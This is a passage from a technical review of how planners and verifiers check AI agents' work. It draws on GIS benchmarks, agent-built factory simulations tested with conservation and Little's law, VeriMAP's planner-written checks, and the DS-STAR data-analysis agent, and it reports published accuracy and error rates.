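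*ThinkGeo* (Shabbir, Munir and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 436 tasks based on satellite and aerial photographs, such as measuring distances or counting damaged buildings. GPT-4o chose the right tool in 64% of steps and the right arguments in 33%, and gave a correct final answer to 12% of the tasks. Mistral-7B got none of the arguments right but still answered 11% of the tasks correctly. On a separate score for answers grounded in the image, GPT-4o got 20% and Mistral-7B got 5%. These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current agents perform. The paper's examples of failure include calculations that ignore units, the same kind of mistake as in the flood example.

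*GISAgentBench* (Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, compares the output file itself with a correct one. It adapts 349 tasks from questions that map analysts asked on a public forum, and solutions take about 12 tool calls on average. The best of six models completed 32.7% of the tasks under strict scoring, although most models came close to the correct output. The researchers excluded Claude Fable 5 because they had used it to produce the reference solutions, which three experts then reviewed.

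Experts had also marked in advance where each task was likely to go wrong. They flagged mismatched coordinate systems in 244 tasks, missing pixel values in 90 and inconsistent units in 47. Tasks with flagged problems failed more often, especially when the problem was faulty shapes or mismatched coordinate systems. This supports recording the coordinate system in the state, although only 45 of the tasks involve satellite or aerial images. The second most common problem, flagged in 180 tasks, was ambiguity about boundaries. For example, a request for buildings "inside" a zone may or may not include those that touch its edge. No field in the record can settle that, so the planner has to state it as a condition.

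Another approach is to train the agent on good examples. According to the survey *Earth Science Foundation Models* (2026), OpenEarthAgent's developers trained it on structured records of verified multi-step analyses. Such training may lead to better tool calls, but it does not by itself check what the tools return.

### When the tool itself is wrong

Munir and colleagues acknowledge that a valid workflow can have the right coordinate system, pixel grid and dates and still produce a wrong result. Many satellite tools are trained models that detect buildings or outline water, and they may fail on a region, season or sensor unlike their training data. Munir and colleagues propose attaching a reliability score between 0 and 1 to each output of such a tool and carrying it forward in the uncertainty field.

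The problem is common. Feng and colleagues report cases where an agent chose the same image-recognition tools as the expert and still got the wrong answer, because the tools' output was wrong. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RSure-Agent*, counted such errors across 1,229 runs of published agents on Earth-Bench (the questions from *Earth-Agent*), ThinkGeo and TerraLogic, a benchmark of long geographic analyses. Of the tasks that relied on tool results, 23% to 41% contained a wrong result with no error message. In at least 82% of those tasks, the agent accepted the wrong result and gave a wrong answer consistent with it.

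Liu and colleagues then built a verifier. Each tool must return evidence with its result, such as the outlines of the objects it counted, its settings and the number of valid pixels. A program first checks that the call succeeded, that the required fields are present and that the call does not repeat an earlier one. The model that runs the agent then judges the result in a separate session, with the image and the evidence but none of the agent's earlier reasoning. It can accept the result, ask for more evidence or reject it. The final answer comes from a fresh session that contains only accepted results and reference notes.

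In one task the agent had to measure the area of small vehicles. The tool's outline also included a swimming pool, so the measured area was 507 m². The programmed checks passed because the fields were complete and the outline was not empty. The model then compared the outline with the image, detected the pool and rejected the result. A refined outline gave 34 m², within the accepted range.

The verifier also sees how well the tool has done on similar tasks:

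r̂ = (n_valid + 1) / (n + 2)

Here n is the number of earlier calls with the same tool settings on the same type of task, and n_valid is the number of those that ran normally in a task with a correct final answer. The formula is a simple version of the reliability score that Munir and colleagues propose. Object detection scored 0.93 on counting tasks, while the change-detection tool scored 0.32 on change-detection tasks. The score is a rough estimate, because a correct call counts against the tool if a later mistake by the agent makes the final answer wrong.

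| GPT-5 as agent and verifier | Earth-Bench | ThinkGeo | TerraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 248 | 436 | 545 |
| Wrong tool results that led to a wrong answer, without verifier | 95.5% | 93.4% | 96.8% |
| The same, with verifier | 69.6% | 71.2% | 75.5% |
| Final answers right, without verifier | 64.9% | 21.1% | 26.4% |
| Final answers right, with verifier | 68.1% | 23.6% | 31.4% |

The rates in the second and third rows are shares of the tasks that contained a wrong tool result, and those tasks differ between the two versions of the agent. Even so, the drop is substantial and appears on all three benchmarks, but about seven in ten affected tasks still ended in a matching wrong answer. The verifier had presumably approved most of these errors, because the answer draws on accepted results. Liu and colleagues do not report the verifier's false acceptance rate for individual results.

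The gain in correct answers is smaller, about eight more questions on Earth-Bench and 27 on TerraLogic. A version without the reliability estimate kept between half and two thirds of this gain. On Earth-Bench, the full verifier used 19% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) and took 4% more time per question.

The verifier can accept a result that does not answer the question. In 520 tasks, the verifier asked for more evidence and later accepted a result, but only 47% of those tasks ended with the right answer. One task was to find the average surface temperature of the Sahara from June to September 2018, but the files stopped in August. The agent noticed the gap, and the verifier accepted the computed average because it was correct for the seven images available. The benchmark required an answer, so the agent picked the closest option, which was wrong. Munir and colleagues' admissibility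 test could stop such a run if it compared the time window with the dates in the question. The system would also need permission to decline to answer, as in Afoud and Wu's design.

### Where an agent is unnecessary

Munir and colleagues also recommend leaving operations that require consistent execution and no judgement to ordinary programs, which an agent may call. Examples are correcting an image for the atmosphere, converting it to a fixed coordinate system, computing a vegetation index and running a trained detector over thousands of images. The agent decides which sensor, area and period suit the question.

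They consider it premature to use an agent when nobody can check its intermediate states against anything external, for example because reference data are missing. This may rule out much current work. *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS* (2026), a review of language models in map analysis, found few methods that check a generated claim against the map layer it describes, and no field test of the proposed safeguards in a working system.

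The area calculation in the flood example belongs with the routine operations. A fixed program that reads the pixel size and coordinate system from the file would not have used the old pixel area of 100 m², and the verifier would have had one fewer number to check.

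## Factory simulation, with checks taken from physical and queueing laws

A verifier can compare a satellite agent's record with the image file, but an unbuilt factory has no such file. An agent that simulates one can still test its work against laws that hold in any factory, such as that parts do not vanish and that an operator does not process parts at a stopped station. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) tried such checks on agent-built simulations in *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*.

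A discrete-event simulation jumps from one event to the next, such as the arrival of a part or the breakdown of a machine. Engineers use it to estimate a production line's output before paying for the line. The agents used SimuLean, a simulator the two researchers developed, and called commands that add a machine, connect it to a buffer or set a processing time. The structured state is the resulting list of elements, connections and settings.

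### The tasks and the gate

The 18 tasks range from a single machine to two published production lines. In one, the agent must find the hourly output and each machine's utilisation (the share of time it is busy) for four machines in a row, with room for three parts between each machine and the next. In other tasks the agent then uses the simulation, for example to choose buffer sizes, so an error in the simulation can lead to a bad decision. Claude Opus 5.5 was the main model and Claude Sonnet 5.5 the second. Each attempt ran in a fresh session without human help.

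Before anyone uses a simulation, it must pass a gate, a programmed check that builds it and runs it briefly. The run must end without an error, a stall or a deadlock, in which elements wait for each other forever. The grader applies a stricter test that doesn't use the agent's own report. It runs the agent's simulation and a correct reference simulation 100 times each, and the two must agree within 5% on output and utilisation and within 15% on queue contents and waiting times.

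Of 243 attempts, 207 passed the grader, six stopped at the token limit and 30 ended in silent errors. The gate caught none of the 30, partly because the study calls an error silent only if the simulation passes the gate. More informatively, the gate blocked none of the 216 runs that included it. In an ablation without the gate, 23 of 27 attempts were valid, compared with 24 of 27 with it.

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira then seeded 45 defects into correct simulations to test the gate. The gate rejected four, all missing connections that caused a closed line to deadlock. A simulation with a wrong route, processing time, unit or capacity still builds and runs.

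### One mistake, fifteen times

| Mistake | Silent errors | Flagged by the behavioural checks |
|---|---|---|
| Operator counted as busy during a break | 15 | 15 |
| Demand doubled a second time | 9 | 0 |
| Wrong time unit | 3 | 1, by accident |
| Priority rule added that the task did not contain | 2 | 0 |
| Forklift handling different from the task's description | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 16 |

Half of the errors came from one task, in which an operator takes breaks. The agents stopped the two stations for the break but not the operator. If a part was in process when the break began, the operator stayed assigned to it and the simulator recorded the break as working time. This gave the operator a utilisation of 0.94 instead of 0.88. In an eight-hour shift with a half-hour break, for instance, 422 minutes of work is a utilisation of 0.88, and counting the break as work raises that to 452 minutes,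 or 0.94.

Output and queue contents were correct, because the stations did stop. The error of about 7% is only slightly outside the grader's margin, but it would matter to an engineer deciding whether the operator has time for a third station.

The mistake appeared in 15 of the 18 attempts at this task, with both models and in every version of the experiment. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira trace it to their simulator, which attaches breaks to stations and has no calendar for operators. When Opus instead wrote the simulation in Python with SimPy, a simulation library, all three attempts were right. The instructions for the SimPy attempts defined utilisation as time "busy working on a part", which nearly rules out counting a break. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, so the definition may not fully explain the improvement, but a planner can supply one with very little effort.

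### Conservation and Little's law

Since the gate had caught nothing, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira wrote eight behavioural checks, which are programmed checks on what a simulation does when it runs. Like most of the five audits for satellite data, they need no reference answer. The paper describes four of them:

- parts reach the end of the line;
- the simulation neither creates nor loses parts;
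- the averages obey Little's law;
- no operator or vehicle works while the station it serves is stopped.

Little's law states that the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each spends inside:

L = λW

*Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) gives the example of a chip factory that starts 1,000 silicon wafers a day and has an average of 45,000 in process. Wafers must therefore spend an average of 45 days there, regardless of the number of machines or the order of work.

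Suppose an agent simulates this factory for 90 days, starting empty, and every wafer takes exactly 45 days. 90,000 wafers have then entered, 45,000 have left and 45,000 are still inside, so the conservation check passes. If only 44,000 had left, with the same number inside, the simulation would have lost 1,000 wafers. Little's law can expose a different fault. If a long simulation reported 45,000 wafers in process but an average stay of 30 days, at least one of its figures would be wrong, perhaps because it began timing each wafer too late.

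| Test | Silent errors caught, of 30 | Correct simulations refused, of 207 | Seeded defects caught, of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build-and-run gate | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Eight behavioural checks | 16 | 21 | 11 |
| Comparison with the reference | all, by definition | none, by definition | 32 |

The eight behavioural checks flagged 16 of the silent errors (53%). The check on stopped stations flagged 15 of these and raised no false alarms. The other seven flagged only one more and raised all 21 false alarms, so a simulation flagged by the full set was more likely to be right than wrong.

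Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira finalized the checks before applying them, but wrote them knowing how the agents had failed. They therefore call the result exploratory and treat 16 of 30 as an upper bound. They also calculated their confidence interval of 36% to 70% as if the 30 errors were separate cases, although half are the same mistake repeated. The checks reliably found one of the five kinds of mistake in the table. They caught 24% of the seeded defects, which may be a better guide to how they would perform on new errors, although defects that researchers plant may not resemble those that agents make.

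The agents never received the results of these checks, so the experiment does not measure how well they repair their errors. Retrying without those results would probably have done little to fix the break error, because fresh attempts often repeated it.

### Why correct simulations failed the checks

Most of the false alarms came from applying Little's law to a short run of one material-handling task with a large queue of incoming parts. The law relates long-run averages. In the 90-day wafer simulation, the number of wafers in the factory climbs from zero to 45,000 over the first 45 days and then stays there, so it averages 33,750. The finished wafers spent 45 days in the factory, which by Little's law gives an average of 45,000. A correct simulation therefore falls 25% short of the law's figure. Over 900 days the gap would shrink to 2.5%.

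Little and Graves call these distortions end effects. End effects also explain the one accidental success in the table of mistakes, where the check flagged a simulation with the wrong time unit only because the run was too short. Two more false alarms came from a production line that finished few parts during the short run.

Running the check for longer would help, as would using the version of the law in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011), which is exact over any period. This version counts the time every item spent inside during the period, including items that have not left. In the 90-day example, the average becomes 33.75 days, and 1,000 × 33.75 is exactly 33,750.

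After this repair, the check can detect only counting errors. The exact version follows from the definitions of the three averages, so a program that computes all three from one complete log will find that they agree, even if the simulated factory is unrealistic. SimuLean's developers already test the counting with 43 reference simulations that run after every change to the simulator's code. This may be why the checks based on conservation and Little's law found no real errors in what the agents built.

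The laws should be more useful when an agent writes or changes the simulator itself. *ISOMORPH* (2026), which presents a supply-chain simulator, recommends its conservation laws as a test for users to run after they add their own control rules.

### Consistent simulations of the wrong factory

The remaining errors were misreadings of the task. One request said that demand "has doubled", and the simulation supplied with it already included the increase, but all nine attempts doubled demand again. A simulation with that much demand still conserves parts and obeys Little's law, so checks based on those laws would not catch the error.

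Time units escape for a similar reason. If an agent reads minutes as hours, the arrival rate falls to a sixtieth and the time inside grows sixtyfold, so their product does not change:

(λ/60) × (60W) = λW

Two attempts made this mistake and still found the best way to distribute buffer space, while reporting an output 60 times too low.

The request about demand was ambiguous, and a human engineer might have misread it too. The agents asked no questions, but they reported their assumptions, so a reader who knew what the request meant could have caught the error. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira suggest asking the agent to list ambiguities before it builds anything, but they did not test this.

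A program can compare a simulation with its specification if both are in a form it can read. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, built such a verifier for MOOSE, a physics simulator whose input files list each term of the equations. The verifier reads the equations from the file and compares them with the intended ones, without running the simulation or using a language model. It flagged 1,286 of 1,313 deliberate changes to the physics and marked the other 27 as unresolved. It also passed all 962 rewrites that left the physics unchanged.

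Those tests used specifications from experts. In ordinary use, the language model must extract the specification from the request, which it may misread. Song and colleagues found that the verifier's report then sometimes led a model to change correct code to match its own misreading. As they corrected the specification step by step, the report became more useful than asking the model to check itself. If an agent misread the request and doubled the demand in the specification, the verifier would approve the result. A planner's conditions have the same weakness, which also matters in data analysis, where agents misread the scope of a question.

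### Comparing independent simulations

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira also had agents rebuild a published simulation of a welding workshop for offshore wind foundations. Every agent-built version was consistent and came with a plausible report. Three versions written in Python all gave about 5.1 working days per foundation, but the published simulation, built by experts, gave 4.84.

The researchers traced the gap to an error in the published simulation, which reserved the wrong crane for one operation. The corrected simulation gave 4.98 days. Nine new versions that agents built from a corrected specification came within 0.4% of this figure.

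The paper concludes that an independent simulation is the check that matters, and that agents make it practical to build a simulation twice. The workshop case supports this, since nothing inside the published simulation had revealed its error. But Opus built all the new versions from one specification, which an author of the original simulation had prepared. In the demand task, nine attempts by two models shared the same wrong reading, so comparing them would not have exposed the error.

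### Laws without a separate verifier

These experiments test domain laws written as code, but not a separate verifier role, because a single agent planned, built and reported each simulation.

*From Manufacturing Event Logs to Simulation* (Reider, Döring and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a factory's event log into a simulation and includes an evaluator agent as a verifier. The evaluator compares the generated code with the values that other agents extracted from the log, and sends discrepancies back to a coding agent. The evaluator and the coding agent used the same model, Qwen 3.6, and the evaluator tended to accept discrepancies that it should have returned.

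In one run, the simulation completed all 18 jobs in a period when the real factory completed three. The system had shortened the time between arrivals without justification and mishandled jobs that were unfinished when the recording stopped. Reider and colleagues recommend using an evaluator from a different model family and automatically comparing simulated output with the number of jobs in the log, which does not require a language model. They made only one run on each of three excerpts from a single event log, too few to estimate how often an evaluator misses such errors.

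## VeriMAP, in which the planner writes the checks first

The evaluator in Reider and colleagues' factory system had to judge for itself which discrepancies mattered, and it accepted some that it should have returned. In VeriMAP, the planner makes that judgement before an executor has produced anything, by writing the checks for each step along with the step. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and compares it with simpler designs.

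### From a task to a verdict

The planner splits the task into subtasks and arranges them in a graph, where an arrow from one subtask to another means that the second needs the first one's output. Each subtask has an instruction, named inputs, named outputs and a set of checks. Inputs and outputs are JSON objects, which are lists of names and values that a program can read. For the rainfall task, the entry for the join might look like this:

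| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | S2 |
| Instruction | add each reading's region from the station list |
| Inputs | S1.march_readings, S1.station_list |
| Output | readings_with_region |
| Python check | `assert len(outputs["readings_with_region"]) == len(inputs["march_readings"])` |
| Natural-language check | every region comes from the station's current entry |

A coordinator, which is an ordinary program, runs the subtasks one at a time in an order that respects the arrows. The executor receives the instruction and the named inputs but never the original task, so it can't see anything the planner leaves out. The executor can reason and call tools for up to 20 rounds.

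The verifier then runs the Python checks and has a language model, equipped with the executor's tools, judge the others. If any check fails, the verifier rejects the subtask, whereas in the averaged score proposed for satellite data, good results elsewhere could offset a failure.

After a rejection, the executor tries again with its previous output and the reason for the failure, either the error message from the code or the model's explanation. If the third attempt fails too, the planner receives the old plan, along with a record of the failed subtask and the two generations of subtasks before it. The planner then writes a new plan, and execution restarts from the beginning. If five plans fail, the coordinator reports failure.

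### One failed check and one retry

In the conference version of the paper, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include the code of one check, written for a competition problem. The task is to find a number that does not solve this equation for any value of a:

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0

The first subtask rearranges the equation:

a = −(x⁴ + x³ − 2x²) / (x⁴ − 3x² − 4)

In the second, the executor has to find the values of x that make the denominator zero, and it correctly answers −2 and 2. In the third, it has to give the final answer, and it gives both numbers again. But substituting −2 into the original equation gives 0 = 0, so −2 is a solution for every a. Substituting 2 gives 16 = 0, which is never true, so the only correct final answer is 2.

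A generic verifier in one of the comparison systems used the same reasoning as the executor and accepted both numbers because they make the denominator zero. The planner's check substitutes each proposed number into the original equation and simplifies. It fails if the result is zero or still contains *a*. The check failed for −2, with the message that this number is always a root. The executor tried again with that message and returned 2, which passed.

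The check worked because it went back to the original equation and did not depend on the executor's argument. But the plans differed too. VeriMAP's third subtask also received the result of the first, so its executor had more information.

The code would also accept an empty list, because it only tests the numbers that are there. The planner's instructions call for several checks per subtask, and another check may have required a non-empty answer.

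### Four designs compared

The main experiments used GPT-4.1 as the planner and the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini as the executor and model-based verifier. Newer models have superseded both, so the comparison between designs is more informative than the scores. One baseline is a single agent that works on the whole task with the same tools. Another has a planner and executors but no verifier. A third adds a generic verifier, which is a model with tools that judges each result against the subtask's instruction.

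| Correct answers (%) | Tasks | GPT-4o-mini alone | GPT-4.1 alone | Plan, no verifier | Plan, generic verifier | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions that draw on several news articles) | 500 | 61.2 | 68.4 | 67.0 | 77.6 | 78.2 |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 164 | 81.1 | 90.2 | 78.9 | 89.0 | 93.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (programs that use several libraries) | 74 | 27.0 | 36.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 40.5 |
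| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 500 | 90.0 | 91.8 | 57.2 | 87.0 | 93.6 |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 500 | 25.0 | 40.8 | 21.4 | 29.0 | 41.2 |

On GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of the problems alone but only 57% when it executed GPT-4.1's plans without checks on the parts. This fits Aksu's argument that decomposition loses reliability unless checks restore it. Most of the verifiers' gain on this test came from recovering that lost accuracy.

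VeriMAP beat a single GPT-4.1 agent by 1.8 points on GSM8K (nine problems), 0.4 points on Olympiads (two problems out of 500), and three programs out of 74 on BigCodeBench-Hard. Its largest gain was 9.8 points on MultiHopRAG, but the generic verifier did almost as well there, so the planner's checks can't explain much of that gain.

Task-specific checks had their clearest advantage over the generic verifier on BigCodeBench-Hard and Olympiads, about 12 points on each. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the generic verifier did not improve the score. However, VeriMAP differs from the planning baselines in more than its checks. It passes named fields between subtasks, whereas the baseline without a verifier passes the raw text of earlier steps. The generic verifier was added to that same baseline.

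Results from a version limited to a single pass through the plan raise more doubt about what caused the gains. According to the paper's appendix, this version did not retry or replan after a failed check, so the verdicts could not have changed the answers. Yet the system with the generic verifier scored 82.0% on GSM8K, 25 points above the system without one. Either retries took place after all, or the two systems differed in something besides the verdicts.

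Replanning did help VeriMAP. The full system scored more than nine points higher than the single-pass version on both BigCodeBench-Hard and Olympiads. With the generic verifier, replanning added nothing on BigCodeBench-Hard and about five points on Olympiads.

### Losses with other planners

Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 as planners. GPT-4o-mini remained the executor.

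| Correct answers (%) | Claude alone | Claude plans, generic verifier | Claude plans, VeriMAP | o3 alone | o3 plans, generic verifier | o3 plans, VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG | 84.4 | 79.0 | 64.6 | 31.8 | 65.8 | 55.8 |
| HumanEval | 95.7 | 86.4 | 87.6 | 95.5 | 87.8 | 89.0 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 27.8 | 22.2 | 32.4 | 39.2 | 28.4 | 40.5 |
| GSM8K | 61.4 | 84.6 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 89.6 | 95.6 |
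| Olympiads | 34.2 | 38.1 | 47.7 | 58.6 | 56.9 | 68.4 |

On MultiHopRAG with Claude as the planner, VeriMAP scored 20 points lower than Claude alone and 14 lower than the generic verifier. With o3 as the planner, it also scored lower than the generic verifier. On HumanEval, both models did better alone than as planners for a weaker executor. Xu and colleagues suggest that when a model already does very well on a task, writing a good plan may be harder than solving the task itself.

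The kind of check probably matters as well. In the main experiment, VeriMAP applied about seven natural-language checks to each MultiHopRAG task but only one Python check for every four tasks. Verification therefore relied almost entirely on GPT-4o-mini's judgement, and a single objection was enough to reject a result.

VeriMAP's 34-point gain over Claude alone on GSM8K is weak evidence for the design, because in the conference version Xu and colleagues attribute the single agent's low score to prompts and formatting written for GPT-4.1. The 9.8-point gain on Olympiads with o3 is more convincing. With the open model gpt-oss-120b as planner, VeriMAP outscored the same model alone on four of the five benchmarks, including by 4.4 points on Olympiads and 11.8 on MultiHopRAG.

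Training the planner gave mixed results. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 300 pairs of plans, training it to prefer plans that had led to a verified success over plans that had failed verification. Accuracy rose by nearly four points on Olympiads and fell by 13 on MultiHopRAG. Because the planner also writes the checks, this training may also favor lenient checks.

### When the checks were wrong

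Xu and colleagues report wrong verdicts as shares of all tasks. On GSM8K, VeriMAP's checks approved a wrong answer in 6.4% of tasks, and 93.6% of its answers were right. The two figures add up to 100%, so the checks approved every wrong answer that remained. Dividing the other figures in the same way gives these rates:

| | VeriMAP: wrong answers approved | VeriMAP: right answers refused | Generic verifier: wrong answers approved | Generic verifier: right answers refused |
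|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG | 97% | 6% | 84% | 18% |
| HumanEval | 35% | 20% | unclear | 1% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 39% | 53% | 100% | 0% |
| GSM8K | 100% | 0.4% | 98% | 2% |
| Olympiads | 94% | 2% | 92% | 5% |

These rates assume that the counts refer to final answers. One figure conflicts with that assumption, because the generic verifier's wrong approvals on HumanEval outnumber the wrong final answers. If the counts instead come from the first pass, VeriMAP's checks approved 81% of the wrong Olympiads answers and rejected 70% of the correct BigCodeBench-Hard programs.

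Judging a verifier by final answers also makes it look worse than it is, because this leaves out errors that the checks caught and the executor corrected. The rates still describe what a user would receive. On Olympiads, about 58% of the answers that VeriMAP's checks approved were wrong.

The checks behaved differently on programs, which can be tested by running them. On BigCodeBench-Hard they passed 17 of 44 wrong programs, while the generic verifier passed all 53 in its system. But they also rejected 16 of the 30 correct programs. Those 16 still counted towards VeriMAP's score. On HumanEval, the share of answers that were correct and the share that were correct but rejected add up to more than 100%, so the scoring must have included rejected programs. If rejected programs had been discarded, VeriMAP would have delivered only 14 correct programs on BigCodeBench-Hard.

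The strict rule may explain some of the refusals, because a false alarm from any of the roughly 17 checks per task is enough to reject a correct program. At the 2% false-alarm rate assumed for the satellite audits, 28% of correct programs would be refused. The tests can also be wrong. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) examined 100 invalid tests written by language models and found that 28 checked for behaviour the specification did not require. Another 19 used the wrong function or called the right one incorrectly.

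Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with *Veritas*, a system that is given a task and its starting state, but no solution, and writes a verifier before any attempt is made. Its verifiers, like those written by seven ordinary coding agents, erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions. All the systems used the same model, and the study measured their agreement with the official verdicts on customer-service tasks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ordinary agents ranged from 0.16 to 0.73 and Veritas reached 0.79. The instructions and materials given to the author of a check can therefore matter a great deal.

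Veritas instructs its model to make each check as loose as possible while still separating right from wrong, and to declare a requirement unchecked if the available evidence isn't enough to judge it. It also tests each new verifier on work known to be wrong, such as the unchanged starting state, and has the model rewrite any verifier that accepts that work. Testing VeriMAP's equation check on an empty list in the same way would reveal its gap.

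Such a trial cannot find every gap. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a generated test for Django, a web framework, that correctly failed on the unrepaired code. The test covered only part of the required behaviour, so it then passed an agent's patch that the official tests rejected.

### What the checks cost

Xu and colleagues report that VeriMAP cost about a tenth of a cent more per task than a single agent, at 2025 prices. The executor cost the most, followed by the verifier and then the planner. VeriMAP's planner cost more than the generic design's because it also wrote the checks. The verifier cost less on programming tasks because running Python code requires no model call.

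VeriMAP averaged 1.85 plans per task on BigCodeBench-Hard, compared with 1.07 for the generic verifier. Xu and colleagues attribute the extra work to errors that only VeriMAP detected, but its rejections of correct programs suggest that some of the extra work was unnecessary.

### Whether agents follow the plan

A check attached to a step is useful only if the agent carries out that step. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan and then gave it to an ordinary agent in its prompt. Nothing forced the agent to follow it. A program matched the declared steps to the agent's actions and counted a plan as followed if all of its steps occurred in order, even with other actions in between.

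| Share of runs that followed the plan | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| Mind2Web (tasks on recorded websites) | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| WebArena (tasks on working copies of websites) | 68% | 42% | 61% |

Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven. This measure of plan-following is rough. On a sample of 100 runs, it agreed with two human readers at 0.31 and 0.34 on the scale used for Veritas, and the readers agreed with each other at only 0.35.

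VeriMAP's coordinator prevents this kind of departure by issuing one subtask at a time. Oota and colleagues tested similar enforcement, in which a program controlled the order of work. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 48% to 92% in the best version, which ran several complete plans and chose among the results. The version closest to VeriMAP's first pass, with one fixed plan and no revisions, reached 56%. With that version, Qwen's rate rose from 54% to 55% and Gemma's from 15% to 52%.

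The plans that were followed were not necessarily good. A model's ratings of plan quality barely correlated with success on ALFWorld (at most 0.18). A planner's checks are also hard to judge by reading the plan, because a clear and sensible plan can rest on a misunderstanding of the task.

### When the planner misreads the task

A planner that misunderstands the request puts the same mistake, such as the doubled demand in the factory case, into both its instructions and its checks. A correct result then fails the checks, and the executor receives feedback directing it toward a wrong one. VeriMAP has little protection against this because the executor does not see the original task and the verifier applies the planner's conditions.

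Language models do make this kind of misreading when they write tests. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) describes a requirement that users can see advertisements posted by anyone. The model read "can" as "must" and treated a user who had not seen an advertisement as a violation. Of 14 test cases that contradicted the intended meaning, nine came from one sentence about professors and their colleagues. Writing more checks from the same misreading would repeat the mistake.

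Even tests that cover every requirement can also miss errors. In 239 stages of *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend software in stages, the agent's own tests covered every criterion and passed, but the hidden tests failed. Faulty logic or a misread specification accounted for 54% of these cases. The benchmark groups the two causes together, so the share due to misreading alone is unknown.

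Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, argue that a program and its tests can agree with each other and both contradict the specification if they come from one interpretation. They planted 46 faults in three small services and compared the builder's own tests with those of a separate verifier. A verifier in a fresh session found more of the faults, while using a model from another provider added nothing. But the builder had understood the specifications and written correct programs, so the experiment shows that a second author notices missing tests, without measuring how often it would correct a misreading.

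Having a second agent write the checks can at least expose a misreading when the two agents disagree. In *As You Wish* (2026), a system that plans missions for farm robots, one agent writes the plan and another writes a formal specification of what the mission must achieve. They share no information at that stage, and a program then tests the plan against the specification. But both agents use Claude, so an ambiguous request may mislead them in the same way.

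Some conditions can come directly from the user's question. In a version of Afoud and Wu's design without a planner, the answer to a question beginning with "who" must be a person or organization, not an attribute of one. A planner can't distort this condition, but the condition excludes only answers of the wrong type.

The verifier could also judge the final answer against the original task. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), models judged 46 false answers that agents gave after a tool presented its results misleadingly. The models rejected all 46 only when they received the missing facts and were asked whether the answer was correct, rather than whether the output supported it. Changing the question alone did not help. The researchers selected these answers for the test, so the perfect score may not hold elsewhere. The result suggests adding a final check to VeriMAP that uses the original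 request and the source data and does not depend on the planner's conditions.

None of these methods can determine the intended meaning of an ambiguous request. Sion and April propose that a person approve the conditions before the builder starts, with unresolved ambiguities listed as open questions, but their experiment did not include that step.

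## DS-STAR and RADAR, and the errors a verifier left behind

VeriMAP's planner writes conditions for a result before the result exists. DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent from Google Cloud, instead has a language model judge after each step whether the plan so far is enough to answer the user's question. A later audit of DS-STAR's failed runs suggests which errors this kind of check misses.

### How DS-STAR works

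Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DS-STAR*, describe a loop of several roles. In the main experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro played all of them.

1. For each data file, an analyzer writes a short Python script that loads the file and prints its main properties, such as the column names and a few example rows. The printed text becomes the file's description.
2. The planner reads the question and the descriptions and proposes one simple first step.
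3. A coder turns the plan into a script and runs it. If the script crashes, a debugger repairs it.
4. The verifier reads the question, plan, code and output, and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether they are enough.
5. After a "No", a router decides whether the plan needs another step or contains a wrong one. It deletes a wrong step along with everything after it, and the planner writes a replacement.

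The loop ends when the verifier answers "Yes" or after 20 rounds. If it reaches the limit, DS-STAR returns its current answer, whereas VeriMAP's coordinator would report failure.

One published log is about card fees. The task is to find how much more a merchant would have paid in February 2023 if the rate in a certain fee rule had been 99 instead of 60. In round 3, the script found payments of €686.48 under that rule, which gives an increase of

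(99 − 60) × 686.48 / 10,000 = €2.68

The verifier answered "No" and the router identified the third step as wrong. The planner's replacement copied the figure of 686.48 from the deleted step, so it led to €2.68 again, and the verifier again answered "No". In round 5, the script recalculated the payments and got the same €2.68, but the verifier answered "Yes".

Either €2.68 is correct and the verifier rejected it twice, or it is wrong and the verifier eventually approved it. The second rejection had some merit, since a figure from a rejected step should not carry over into the next one (StateGuard, a later case, tracks such leftovers). But a bare "No" gives the router no reason for the rejection.

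The approved script also matched payments to the fee rule on only five attributes. An earlier step of the plan had listed others, including the merchant's monthly volume and fraud rate. Whether leaving them out changes the amount depends on what the rule contains, which a program could look up.

### Scores and ablations

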